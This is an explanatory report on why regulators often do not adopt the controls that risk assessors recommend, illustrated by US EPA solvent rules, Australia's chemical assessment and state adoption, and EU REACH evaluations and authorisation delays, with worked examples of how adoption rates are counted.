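# When Regulators Do Not Carry Out What Risk Assessors Recommend: Chemicals, Other Products and AI Systems

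## How risk assessment is separated from decisions, and how a gap is measured

Governments that regulate dangerous products often split the work between two bodies. A risk assessor estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and may recommend controls, which are measures that reduce the risk, such as a ban, an exposure limit, a condition of use or a technical safeguard. A decision-maker (a regulator, a minister, a group of states) can impose those controls but usually does not have to. Governments use this arrangement for industrial chemicals, workplace air, aircraft, medicines and medical software. Artificial intelligence has a looser version, in which an external evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims) often reports to the developer, which is also the decision-maker.

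The gap is the difference between the controls that risk assessors recommended and the controls that are in force and obeyed. Some gaps result from neglect, and others from a regulator's considered and defensible decision to reject a recommendation.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Trichloroethylene (TCE) is a solvent that factories use to degrease metal parts and to make refrigerants. In December 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a press release, quoted in Hunker's *Generations Used It For Decades*, that TCE causes liver cancer, kidney cancer and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A hazard is a substance's capacity to do harm, so TCE has the same hazard in a sealed drum as in an open tank. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches a person, how often and for how long. Risk is the probability of harm under a given exposure, and it is much higher for a worker who leans over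 the open tank every day than for the owner of the sealed drum. These definitions follow those of the International Programme on Chemical Safety, as reprinted in *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards* (Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues, 2026).

Some laws restrict substances on the basis of hazard alone. If European regulators classified ethanol as a carcinogen, the EU's law on biocides would bar its use as a disinfectant, but people could still drink it. The case for such rules rests on the assumption that some hazards have no safe dose. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues, experts convened by Germany's federal risk assessment institute, reject that assumption for most effects and argue that even where it holds, regulators can set limits based on probability.

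### The Red Book and its four steps

During the 1970s, American agencies fought bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and some critics feared that policy preferences were distorting the science. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, commonly called the Red Book. It defines risk assessment as using factual evidence to describe the health effects of exposure to hazardous materials and situations. It defines risk management as weighing policy options and choosing among them, considering the results of the assessment along with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns.

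An assessment has up to four steps. The figures for TCE here are invented.

1. Hazard identification: the assessor determines whether the chemical causes a particular effect, for example whether TCE causes kidney cancer.
2. Dose-response assessment: the assessor works out how the probability of the effect rises with exposure. Suppose each part per million (ppm) of TCE in the air, breathed over a working life, adds 2 cancers per 1,000 workers.
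3. Exposure assessment: the assessor estimates how much people take in, before or after controls. Suppose 20,000 workers breathe 0.5 ppm on average.
4. Risk characterisation: the assessor combines the results and states the uncertainty. The added risk per worker is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, which makes 20 extra cancers among the 20,000.

Whether 20 cancers justify shutting a production line is a question for risk management.

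The figure of 20 cancers depends partly on the assessor's judgment. Most evidence comes from animals at high doses, so the assessor has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the risk at the lower doses people meet. A straight-line model gives 20 cancers, a model with a threshold above 0.5 ppm gives none, and the data may not show which model is right. The Red Book calls such choices "risk assessment policy" and attributes part of the controversy over regulation to people confusing them with the later decision about what to do. It therefore asks agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management. It also asks them to set out their methods of inference in advance in written guidelines, explain in each assessment why they chose one inference over another, and submit major assessments to independent scientists for review before announcing a regulation.

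The committee did not recommend separate organisations for assessors and regulators, and it rejected two proposals to create them. A bill in Congress, H.R. 638, would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists whose findings would bind the agencies. An industry body, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a part-time panel whose findings would only be presumed valid. The committee reasoned that assessors would still make policy choices in a separate body, which would have to answer for those choices politically. Assessors and regulators also need to talk, because new control options come up while a decision is under way, and separation tends to put the two on different timetables. The committee had seen this timing problem at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which assesses workplace hazards for a different agency to regulate.

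The committee admitted that it had little evidence for this advice. It compared agencies with different structures, found no structure that clearly produced better assessments, and called any prediction about reorganisation "unavoidably judgmental".

EPA has since tried both arrangements. In 1985 it set up the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), whose scientists worked out how toxic individual chemicals are. According to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), a report by ProPublica, the agency kept the programme apart from the offices that write regulations to protect it from industry influence. In April 2026 the deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, issued a memo that ended the programme and gave its work to those offices. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the memo as part of a wider shift from central assessment to toxicity values that each EPA programme develops for itself.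 The change affects only hazard identification and dose-response assessment. EPA's *Future development and use of risk assessments* (2026) notes that the regulatory offices already did most of the other two steps.

The Western Journal's *Catfish Farmers, Undertakers, Miners Celebrate Major Trump Admin EPA Deregulation* quotes Fotouhi's reasoning, which starts from the same premise as the Red Book, that toxicity assessments contain policy judgements. Since those judgements depend on the statute in question, he concludes, the office that applies the statute should make them. Critics reply that the same offices face the heaviest pressure from the companies they regulate. The Red Book partly supports both sides. It accepts assessors inside a regulatory office, but it relies on outside review and fixed guidelines to keep them honest, and it warns against disruptive reorganisation for an uncertain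 benefit.

### What later reports changed

In the 1990s, the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* extended the scheme from human health to ecosystems. Ecological assessors later added a planning stage in which they agreed with managers on the purpose of the assessment. Other reports that decade recommended giving affected communities a say earlier.

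The National Research Council made the largest revision in *Science and Decisions* (2009), which EPA had commissioned. By then the complaint was that assessments were too slow, with many taking 10 to 20 years. EPA had been working on its TCE assessment since the 1980s and did not expect to finish before 2010. Meanwhile, federal and state agencies kept making decisions without knowing whether those decisions protected health.

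*Science and Decisions* keeps the four steps and the distinction between assessment and management, but begins by asking what could be done about a possible harm. Previously, a sign of harm, such as a positive animal test, led the assessor to ask how large the risk was. In phase I, managers, assessors and other interested parties define the problem and list the options, including doing nothing. In phase II, the assessors plan the study, carry out the four steps for present conditions and for each option, and check that the result is good enough to tell the options apart. If it is not, they return to planning. In phase III, the decision-maker chooses an option after considering the result, costs and other factors.

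A gap is easier to measure when an assessment compares options, because it can then produce a recommendation that an outsider can later check against the decision. An estimate of risk alone leaves nothing definite to adopt or refuse. But a decision-maker who helps to frame the question also gets an early chance to influence the answer. The committee recognized this and wanted EPA to run demonstration projects that would test, among other things, whether its safeguards against such influence worked.

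### From recommendation to compliance

A control that an assessor recommends protects people only after the decision-maker adopts it, it takes legal effect, and the people it binds obey it. Until a decision is made, the default is whatever the law allows without one. For a chemical already on sale, that is normally continued use.

Years can pass between a risk assessment and a decision, even when the same agency is responsible for both. EPA determined in 2014 that the solvent TCE may cause cancer and damage the liver, according to Safety+Health's *Delayed again*. On 17 December 2024 it issued a rule prohibiting all uses, most of them within a year, under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, according to EPA's *Update on the Status of TSCA Risk Management Rule for TCE* (2025). A federal appeals court suspended the rule three days before it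 was to take effect on 16 January 2025. In March 2025 another court lifted the suspension, except for the provisions on certain exempted uses.

AIHA's *Another Postponement for TCE Requirements* (2026) explains that those uses could continue for some years on condition that companies protected their workers. EPA postponed the conditions several times, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) now suspends them until the litigation ends, while the exemptions remain in place. In October 2026 EPA proposed to delay several of the remaining bans from December 2026 to the end of 2027, and it is also reconsidering other parts of the rule, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Additional Compliance Extensions for TCE Rule Amid Broader Reconsideration Effort*.

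A recommendation can fail along this path in four ways.

A recommendation is **not acted on** when the decision-maker rejects the control or never reaches a decision. Inaction is easy to overlook because it usually produces no document to review. The Red Book therefore recommended that independent advisory panels have authority to review the risk assessments behind decisions not to regulate as well as decisions to regulate.

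A recommendation is **weakened** when the decision-maker adopts something milder. The 2024 rule on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, limits workplace air to 0.14 ppm averaged over eight hours. EPA has since asked for comment on limits of 0.47 and 0.50 ppm, according to National Law Review's *EPA Extends Certain Compliance Dates for PCE and CTC Risk Management Rules*. Either limit would allow more than three times the exposure, but EPA has adopted neither.

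A control is **delayed** when it arrives late or its deadlines move. In July 2026, EPA gave private employers until September 2027 to meet the exposure limits for perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. Until a control arrives, nobody can tell whether the recommendation is delayed or will never be acted on.

A control is **not complied with** when it is in force but people ignore it. How often this happens depends partly on enforcement. Mondaq's *EPA Proposes To Extend Compliance Dates For PCE And CTC* reports that, for the same two solvents, EPA staff need the agreement of the head of enforcement, or a delegate, before acting on any part of the rules under reconsideration. This requirement makes breaches less likely to be discovered, though it doesn't show that anyone is breaking the rules.

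All these solvents needed rules of their own. A class-wide control would cover a group of similar products at once, including future ones.

### When a departure from advice is not a failure

The assessor's four steps leave out much that a decision-maker may properly weigh, including feasibility and cost. EPA defends its latest TCE proposal on feasibility grounds, saying that chemical plants ship by-products containing TCE to each other by rail and that, without more time, they might have to burn them, which could strain incinerator capacity. Cost tends to get more attention than it should. The Red Book observes that the firms that pay for a regulation can easily identify themselves and their losses, while the people it saves from cancer rarely can.

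The decision-maker also has to consider what users would switch to and whether a less strict measure would be enough. The OECD's *Government Risk Management Approaches Used for Chemicals Management* describes measures ranging from direct commands to incentives.

Legal authority sets a harder limit. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, another solvent. The rule, the result of a ten-year process, had prohibited 40 uses and imposed workplace requirements on 13 more. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* reports that the court held EPA had exceeded its powers and lacked sufficient evidence. The court's reading of the law binds only courts in its own region, though others may follow it. Still, a regulator has a good reason to decline a recommendation if a court would annul the resulting rule.

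Two cases in the Red Book illustrate this. In the first, an independent board of three scientists advised the Food and Drug Administration against approving the sweetener aspartame. The commissioner overruled the board in a written opinion that disputed its science and corrected its reading of the law. In the second, government scientists from several agencies jointly assessed formaldehyde, and the agencies then regulated it differently. The Red Book committee considered this acceptable because agencies with different statutes can reach different decisions from the same assessment.

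The committee did want evidence that the agency had considered the advice. Lawmakers can require this through a duty to respond, which legally obliges an agency to answer a recommendation, usually in public and by a deadline, but not to accept it. Congress had created something close to this duty in 1981. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates a product as a cancer risk, it must consult a panel of seven scientists and include their evaluation in its published rule, but it can still disagree with them.

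### Counting adoptions

An adoption rate is the share of recommendations that the decision-maker puts into effect. The table uses invented numbers for an assessor who issues 100 recommendations in one year and an observer who checks on them after two, five and ten years. "Obeyed" means that inspectors found the control in place at at least nine out of ten sites.

| Years since issue | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Refused | Undecided | Adopted in full and obeyed |
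|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| 5 | 40 | 15 | 12 | 33 | 28 |
| 10 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

The first four counts in each row add up to 100, so every count is also a percentage. More than one adoption rate is correct, depending on what is counted and when. A critic of the regulator could report 20% by counting only full adoption within two years, while a defender could report 75% by including partial adoption and waiting ten years. If each partial adoption counts as half, the ten-year rate is 65%. If inspectors check and only full adoption counts, the rate is 40% at ten years and 12% at two.

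The choice of denominator can affect the adoption rate as much as the cut-off date does. After two years the decision-maker has settled only 40 of the 100 recommendations, and has adopted 30 of those 40 at least in part. Counting only the settled recommendations gives a two-year rate of 75%, the same as the defender's figure at ten years. This method favours a decision-maker that settles easy recommendations quickly and leaves hard ones undecided.

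Mixing recommendations of different ages also distorts the adoption rate. Suppose a decision-maker received 100 recommendations ten years ago and another 100 two years ago, all with the histories in the table. It has fully adopted 55 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 37.5% overall. A second decision-maker that behaves the same way but received only the older group has fully adopted 55%. A fair comparison has to follow each recommendation for the same length of time.

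Even then, the rate gives a minor labelling change the same weight as a ban, and the 15 refusals in the last row may include both careful decisions, like the one on aspartame, and neglect. Readers can tell these apart only by the decision-maker's stated reasons.

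## Australia: a national chemicals assessor and separate state regulators

Australia divides the assessment and regulation of industrial chemicals between levels of government, whereas in the United States EPA does both. Under a 1989 Act, a federal body, the National Industrial Chemicals Notification and Assessment Scheme (NICNAS), assessed the chemicals and recommended controls, while the six states and two main territories made most of the decisions about whether to impose them. The Australian Industrial Chemicals Introduction Scheme (AICIS) replaced NICNAS on 1 July 2020 and has the same basic role. Most chemicals that are not medicines, food, pesticides or veterinary products count as industrial, including paints, plastics, fuels and cosmetics.

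NICNAS followed the Red Book's four steps. In 2008 it told the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, that no law required anyone to adopt or even consider NICNAS's recommendations before a new chemical went on sale. No binding agreement set a deadline either. A chemical that NICNAS thought needed controls could therefore stay on the market without them until the states acted.

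NICNAS did have some powers of its own. It could attach a condition of use to a chemical's entry in the national inventory and enforce it as soon as it finished its assessment. A company that wanted to go outside the condition had to submit the chemical for a new assessment. The Productivity Commission wanted to confine NICNAS to science, and NICNAS replied that someone else would then have to exercise these powers. The government eventually gave the assessor more powers instead. *Strengthening Australia's Chemical Regulation* (Gabriela, Leong and colleagues, 2022) describes AICIS as mainly an assessor, but one that can also cancel certificates and remove chemicals from the inventory as a "risk manager of last resort".

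### Three routes from one assessment

NICNAS sent its workplace recommendations to the office of a national safety council and its public health recommendations to a national poisons committee. These bodies set national standards, which the states wrote into their own laws. States generally adopted the poisons committee's decisions, and some state laws could incorporate them automatically, according to the National Environment Protection Council (2022). Environmental recommendations went straight to state agencies, because no national body existed to turn them into standards.

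The three routes can be roughly compared because the assessor, the states and the lack of a legal duty were the same on each. According to the Productivity Commission's *Chemicals and plastics regulation* (2008), Australian regulation was broadly effective in managing risks to health and safety but less effective for the environment. A standard-setting body between the assessor and the states may therefore help, but other explanations are possible. Workplace regulation is older, and the amount of a chemical that a river can absorb varies from place to place far more than the amount a worker can safely breathe.

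### Triclosan in four jurisdictions

For a consultation paper published in 2013, the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers asked state officials whether and how they had implemented selected NICNAS recommendations, including four on triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in soaps and other household products. The Department of the Environment's *Environmental Risk Management of Industrial Chemicals* (2015) gives the answers from four jurisdictions, labelled A to D.

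All four had implemented the first triclosan recommendation. Jurisdiction A had also implemented the other three, while B and C had implemented none of them. D had implemented two and did not answer on the last. So a chemical with the same assessed hazards nationwide came under four recommended controls in A but only one in B and C. The department identifies the recommendations only by number, so readers cannot tell whether the ones B and C did not implement were costly or trivial. A "yes" means that officials reported implementing a recommendation, and does not show that companies complied.

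The survey covered six more recommendations, on sodium cyanide, formaldehyde, a petrol additive and tetrachloroethylene (the dry-cleaning solvent that EPA calls perchloroethylene). Adding them to the four on triclosan gives these totals:

| Jurisdiction | Yes | Not directly | No | Not applicable or no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
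| D | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 14 | 9 | 12 | 5 |

The adoption rate is 35% of all 40 answers, or 40% if the five in the last column are excluded. "Not directly" presumably covers states that dealt with the risk by other means, and counting those answers as adoptions raises the 40% to 66%. These rates do not describe the whole country, because the survey used a small selection of recommendations and the table covers only half of the states and territories. The differences between jurisdictions are more informative. Jurisdiction A implemented nine of ten recommendations, and jurisdiction C implemented one.

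### What the official reviews found

The department also cites the conclusions of two 2008 reviews, but no counts from them. One was a Productivity Commission study, which federal and state leaders had requested after naming chemicals and plastics a regulatory "hotspot" in 2006. Its main finding on the environment was that state regulators adopted NICNAS's recommendations infrequently and inconsistently.

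NICNAS commissioned the other review, which looked at its recommendations on "priority existing chemicals", chemicals already in use that it had selected for assessment. The reviewers found that states did not generally adopt these recommendations directly, but sometimes addressed their intent through broader projects or general legislation. This makes uptake hard to count. State environmental agencies usually regulated individual sites rather than each chemical across all its uses, so a strict factory licence could control a chemical in a state that had never formally adopted the recommendation about it.

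Nobody routinely tracked nationally whether states adopted the recommendations. The Department of the Environment reported in 2015 that states still had no systematic process even for considering the environmental recommendations, and that their agencies tended to respond to incidents as they arose. The Productivity Commission had also found little data on environmental outcomes, so even a full count of adoptions would not have shown whether rivers were cleaner. The 60% uptake figure in the department's paper is an assumption about how many recommendations states would adopt under a voluntary national standard.

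AICIS has since opened a public register of the recommendations it refers to standard-setting bodies and state agencies. AICIS says the register gives the status of each recommendation, which should make it possible to calculate an adoption rate in future.

### Why the states seldom acted

The Productivity Commission's first explanation was that the recommendations were optional and no national body turned them into workable rules. It also found that NICNAS had consulted state environment agencies too little, which made some of its recommendations impractical in some states. Industrial relations ministers had signed a memorandum of understanding about NICNAS, but it did little for the environment.

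The vague wording of the recommendations was another obstacle. In an example that the department based on real NICNAS reports, the recommendations were that industry obey existing laws and ensure that "risks to the environment from releases of the chemical are not unreasonable", and that states monitor compliance. This gave a state no limit to write into a factory's licence, so it had more work to do before it could act. NICNAS could hardly be more specific, because there was no national standard and every state had different laws and different waste treatment plants.

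NICNAS completed environmental reports on 150 to 200 new chemicals a year, and the department estimated that 25 to 45 of them could cause harm without proper management. If all eight states and territories had responded to each of those, they would have made 200 to 360 decisions a year. Another 38,500 older chemicals had gone onto the national inventory without any assessment, and the department thought that up to 45% of them, or about 17,000, might need some management. Governments had drawn up national plans for a few notorious groups, such as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), but each plan took more than a year to prepare.

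### The 2021 Act and its register

In August 2008 the Productivity Commission recommended a national body to set environmental standards for chemicals, which every state would adopt. Federal and state leaders agreed that November. Environment ministers held a public consultation in 2013, chose a model in 2015 and released draft legislation in 2020. Parliament did not pass the resulting law, the Industrial Chemicals Environmental Management (Register) Act, until March 2021.

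The ministers considered three models, all built on a single national standard. The department estimated a net benefit over ten years of A$57 million for a voluntary standard, A$112 million for a federal standard that states adopted automatically, and A$105 million for a federal standard that a new federal regulator enforced. The low figure for the voluntary standard depends heavily on the assumed 60% uptake. The department put the benefit to the community at A$181 million under automatic adoption and A$109 million under the voluntary standard, which is almost exactly 60% as much. The ministers chose automatic adoption.

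The federal environment minister now decides where to place chemicals in a register with seven schedules, ordered by increasing environmental risk, according to Power's briefing for the federal parliament, *Industrial Chemicals Environmental Management (Register) Bill 2020*. Schedule 7 will typically mean a ban on import, manufacture and use, while states can control chemicals in schedules 5 and 6 through licences, permits or regulations, according to UL Solutions (2023). The minister can list different uses of one chemical in different schedules. An entry can also cover a whole class of chemicals, which allows class-wide controls.

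Before deciding whether to list a chemical, the minister must consider the latest federal risk assessment, any advice from an expert committee, relevant treaty obligations and public submissions. The minister may also consider social and economic effects. The minister does not have to list a chemical, so an AICIS assessment is still only advice.

The chemicals listed by 2026 are hard to count because one entry may cover many chemicals and one chemical may appear under several uses. Listing was still under way on 23 March 2026, when the federal environment department opened a consultation on 14 classes of chemicals, according to *Global Chemical Compliance*, published by the trade news service ChemLinked. Some of them were PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated compounds.

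The time from assessment to listing is also hard to state. The bill set a minimum for one stage, 20 business days of public comment on most proposals, but the minister can skip this for a new chemical that already has an assessment certificate. The 2026 consultation ran for about a month. The department originally expected predefined controls to keep decision times short, because the minister would only have to match each chemical to a schedule.

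### Which states enforce the register

A listing in the Australian register does not bind anyone by itself, unlike a restriction under EU chemicals law. Each state has to pass a law that applies the register, with or without changes, and then enforce it. So the "automatic" adoption that the ministers chose starts only after a state passes such a law. The federal government applies the register in its own areas of responsibility, such as federal land.

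Under the official roadmap, reproduced in ChemLinked's *Australia to Categorize and Schedule Industrial Chemicals as per Environmental Risks*, governments were to bring the register into their regulatory frameworks by late 2022. The consultancy EnviX has since found laws that explicitly refer to the new standard in only three jurisdictions: Queensland, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. As of October 2024, New South Wales had only recently made its law, according to Gillieatt (2024) in *Making sense of industrial chemical regulation*.

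Tasmania has signed the national agreement but is still developing its own legislation, according to NRE Tas' *Industrial Chemicals Environmental Management Standard (IChEMS)*, an undated page from the state's environment department. Until it passes, the state's environment agency enforces the older requirements. The Victorian Government's *Industrial Chemicals Environmental Management Standard* describes work with other governments to strengthen controls and make them consistent. EnviX's count may miss some controls, because a state can restrict a chemical under general environmental law without naming the register. Still, both the count and Tasmania's page indicate that the register does not yet have legal force in every state.

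### How much should states decide for themselves?

There is a good scientific argument for state discretion. Exposure to a pollutant, and so the risk, depends on where people release it. Assessors have to consider the local population, the quality of sewage treatment and the volume of water in the rivers. In the drier parts of Australia, a creek may consist entirely of industrial effluent. A state with few factories, none of which uses a given chemical, can reasonably spend its inspectors' time on something else. The Minerals Council of Australia, which represents mining companies, supported leaving the register without direct force in the states so that controls could vary by activity and place.

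There is also a democratic argument against states adopting every listing automatically, because doing so in effect lets one federal minister write part of their law. The federal parliament cannot veto the register, and a Senate committee objected to this while the bill was before parliament. The minister replied that a federal veto would change the content of state laws, contrary to the agreement between the governments.

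The main weakness of state discretion is that nothing may prompt a state to review a sensible decision when circumstances change. The department describes a hypothetical state that ignores a new chemical because no company there uses it. Five years later the chemical joins the national inventory, and anyone may import it for its assessed use. A business in that state starts using it, unaware of the controls elsewhere, and contaminates a site before the regulator finds out.

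Companies that operate nationally also complain of having to follow up to eight sets of rules. The department expected consistent rules to save business about A$3 million and stricter controls to cost business about A$59 million over ten years, so this complaint is a weak argument for uniform rules, and the case for them depends on preventing pollution. The department's main example is Sydney Harbour, where cleaning up dioxins has cost about A$200 million and the state has banned commercial fishing. But the department concedes that it is hard to know whether damage on that scale would have occurred under the regulations of 2015.

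The national standard leaves room for compromise because it specifies the environmental result and lets businesses choose how to achieve it, so a state that wants different means does not need a different standard. The industry association Chemistry Australia was more worried that only some states would adopt the standard, which would add costs without making the rules consistent. It asked parliament to delay the scheme until every state had passed its own law, to give the states an incentive to hurry. Parliament did not add this condition, which would have allowed one slow state to delay the whole scheme.

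## The European Union: chemicals found unsafe, and decisions that come late

In the European Union, a restriction on a chemical applies in every member state, so there is no wait for each state to pass its own law, as there is in Australia. The long delays come earlier, after officials find that a chemical needs more controls and before anyone imposes them.

The EU's main chemicals law is the 2006 Regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH). It puts the burden of proof on industry, under the principle of "no data, no market". A company that wants to make or import a substance must register safety information about it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies make or import more than 12,000 substances in quantities above one tonne a year, according to ECHA's *Speeding up the identification of chemicals of concern* (2023).

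### Who assesses and who decides

National authorities investigate individual substances that they suspect of causing harm. Two expert committees at ECHA give opinions on proposed measures. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) covers hazards, exposure and safeguards, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) covers costs, benefits and alternatives. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it in the REACH Committee. The national authorities and RAC are therefore the risk assessors, and the Commission decides with the member states.

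The American Red Book left the decision-maker to weigh costs. In the EU, an advisory committee has already weighed them by the time a case reaches the Commission, so the Commission has fewer good reasons to depart from the advice.

REACH has two main controls. A restriction bans or limits a use of a substance for everyone. Authorisation bans every use of a listed substance after a set date, except by companies that have permission. Authorities can also give a substance a harmonised classification, a formal EU-wide finding that it is, for example, carcinogenic. This affects how companies label and handle the substance and allows authorities to take further measures. The classification does not itself ban the substance, but it can trigger a ban under another law, as it would for ethanol under the biocides law.

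### What followed the evaluations

In a substance evaluation, one country's authority studies the registration data on a suspect substance. If the data do not confirm or dispel the suspicion, ECHA orders the companies to supply more, which the authority also studies. The authority then publishes a conclusion, which may recommend further measures. Any such measure can take effect only after an authority has drawn up a separate proposal, such as one for a classification or a restriction, and taken it through the procedure for that measure.

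The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), which campaigns for stricter environmental rules, checked official records in 2019 to see how often authorities had begun follow-up. According to its *Chemical Evaluation report*, national authorities had completed 94 of 352 planned evaluations by the end of 2018 and had concluded that 46 of the 94 substances needed further measures. They had not begun follow-up for 34 of those 46 (74%), which by default stayed in use.

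*REVEALED* (2019), a press article by the campaign group EEB, describes all 46 substances as unsafe in their current commercial use. ECHA describes such conclusions more mildly, as a need for further risk management at EU level, which can range from a new classification to a ban.

The count may understate how often the authorities act, because it mixes older and newer evaluations. The programme began in March 2012, and some of the 46 conclusions may have been only months old when the EEB checked for follow-up. But most of the 12 follow-ups it includes were only first steps. Ten were proposals for harmonised classification, one was a formal listing as a substance of very high concern, and one was a restriction. If only a restriction counts as adoption, the authorities adopted 1 of the 46 conclusions, or about 2%, in less than seven years.

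Collecting data takes much of the time. The EEB found that authorities resolved a case within a year when companies had supplied good information, but that they had to order more data in 64% of cases. Those cases typically took seven to nine years to conclude, and introducing a control typically took another five to seven, so a company could legally keep using a suspect substance for up to 16 years.

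The authorities explain the second delay by saying that they must formally confirm a hazard before they control it. One country's evaluation does not bind the others. According to ECHA, the measures that confirm a hazard are harmonised classification and listing as a substance of very high concern, and the main controls that can follow are restriction and authorisation. Some substances have to go through several of these procedures one after another, and each can take years. ECHA also cites limited capacity in the member states and in its own committees, and the EEB had also heard that a lack of resources was a major cause of inaction.

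Authorities need to confirm suspicions because many turn out to be wrong or impossible to prove. By the end of 2022, national authorities had assessed 136 substances for cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction and had confirmed the concern for 65. For substances suspected of persisting in the environment, building up in living things and being toxic, they had confirmed 7 of 85. But the 46 substances in the EEB's count had already come through evaluation. The need for confirmation explains why few of them had been restricted by 2018, but not why 34 had no proposal even for a classification, unless officials were still preparing one informally, which the EEB's records might not have shown.

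Later figures come from ECHA itself, and the consultancy CIRS Group summarizes those for 2025 in *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*.

| Period | Evaluations concluded | Further measures recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 to December 2018 (EEB's count) | 94 | 46 | 49% |
| 2012 to December 2022 (ECHA) | 209 | 112 | 54% |
| 2025 only (ECHA) | 14 | 12 | 86% |

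The share for 2025 is based on too few cases to show a trend. The totals cover only what evaluators recommended, so they cannot update the EEB's figure of 34 substances without follow-up. They do show that recommendations continue to accumulate. For about half of the 112 substances, evaluators proposed a harmonised classification as the next step, and any restriction would come after that.

Missing data also remain a problem. In 2025 ECHA checked how companies had responded to its requests for data on 241 substances. About 70% of the companies had supplied the information, and ECHA referred the remaining 30% of cases to national authorities for enforcement.

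ECHA has tried to speed up the work by assessing chemically similar substances together. Between 2019 and 2022 it assessed about 5,000 substances this way. It concluded that about 60% needed no further EU measures and nearly 30% might eventually need some. It needed more data to judge the rest. A class-wide control, which restricts a whole group, stops companies from replacing a banned substance with a close relative. But faster screening sends more substances to the same national authorities and committees. ECHA expected the screening to take some years to make much difference to the number of substances awaiting regulation. In June 2026 it again named the workload of its scientific committees as a limitation, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*.

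### How a company gets permission

Authorisation produces far more decisions than restriction, and its records include both the assessors' advice and the Commission's decisions.

1. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, proposes to identify a substance as one of very high concern, for example because it causes cancer. If opinions differ, ECHA's Member State Committee has to agree unanimously.
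2. The Commission may then put the substance on the Authorisation List with a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it without permission.
3. A company that wants to continue applies for specific uses, normally at least 18 months before the sunset date. It has to show that it adequately controls the risk, or else that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.
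4. RAC and SEAC give a joint opinion, which may propose extra conditions of use, monitoring, or information that the company should provide when it seeks renewal.
5. The Commission has three months from receiving the opinion to put a draft decision to the REACH Committee. If the committee approves the draft, the Commission adopts it.
6. The permission expires after a fixed period. A holder that has found no substitute can ask for a renewal.

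A company that applies on time may keep using the substance after the sunset date until it gets a decision. Any new conditions apply only after that decision.

### How often the Commission follows its committees

In *Assessing the impact of authorisation process as a regulatory tool*, Deubner, Walendzik and colleagues (2024) at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studied whether authorisation made workplaces safer. They examined all 398 applications that had gone through the process by November 2022. For each one, they compared the company's description of its safeguards with the committees' opinion and, where there was one, the Commission's decision.

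RAC judged the companies' existing safeguards effective in 198 cases and inadequate in 189, with 11 unclear. It was satisfied with 48 of the first 100 applications and 70 of the last 98. The documents alone cannot show whether the workplaces had become safer or the applicants had become better at describing them.

In 333 of the 398 cases (84%), the committees proposed new measures (285) or changes to existing ones (48). They advised against authorisation in only seven. Many of the proposals were modest. In 146 of the 333 cases, the committees asked only for monitoring, such as regular measurements of workplace air, and in 184 they proposed conditions such as better ventilation or closed equipment. Monitoring does not reduce exposure by itself, but many of the opinions oblige the company to use the results to reduce exposure further. In one application to use chromium trioxide, a carcinogen,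 for electroplating, RAC found the safeguards adequate but still proposed annual monitoring to check that they remained adequate.

Deubner and colleagues found that the Commission kept the committees' measures unchanged in 188 of 253 decisions (74%). In the other 65, it amended them or added its own, mostly conditions of use. The researchers do not separate stricter changes from milder ones, but they interpret the changes as extra protection for workers. If they are right, the Commission required at least as much control as its advisers wanted in more than 74% of decisions.

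The figure leaves out undecided cases, however. Deubner and colleagues indicate that the committees had proposed measures in all 253 decided cases. That would leave 80 of the 333 applications with proposed measures but no decision, because they were still pending or the company had withdrawn. If those 80 are included, the Commission had adopted the measures unchanged in 56% of cases.

Even so, this rate is much higher than in the Australian survey, and the law helps to explain why. The EU courts have ruled that the Commission may depart from a committee's opinion only if it obtains a further opinion from the same committee or other evidence of at least equal weight. Under the Commission's internal guidelines, staff should also follow the opinions in principle. The advice was usually easy to accept, since it was nearly always to let the company continue on certain conditions.

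Following advice can also be a mistake, but an adoption rate would count it as a success. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* (2024) describes two authorisations that the Commission granted after favourable opinions and the courts later annulled. In one case, the company had supplied too little information for anyone to assess the level of risk. RAC had said so clearly in its opinion, and the Commission granted the authorisation anyway. In the other, the Commission had not properly considered reliable information about alternatives from member states and outside parties.

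### Fourteen and a half months instead of three

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In 2023 the Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry into how long the Commission took to decide on authorisations. Her staff obtained the Commission's figures, met its officials twice and inspected the files on 12 applications.

The Commission took 14.5 months on average to produce a draft decision, although the legal limit is three. The vote in the REACH Committee then took more time. By February 2024 the Commission had completed 189 procedures, only 38 of them within a year of receiving the committees' opinions. The others took up to 54 months. Another 31 were still unfinished after more than 18 months.

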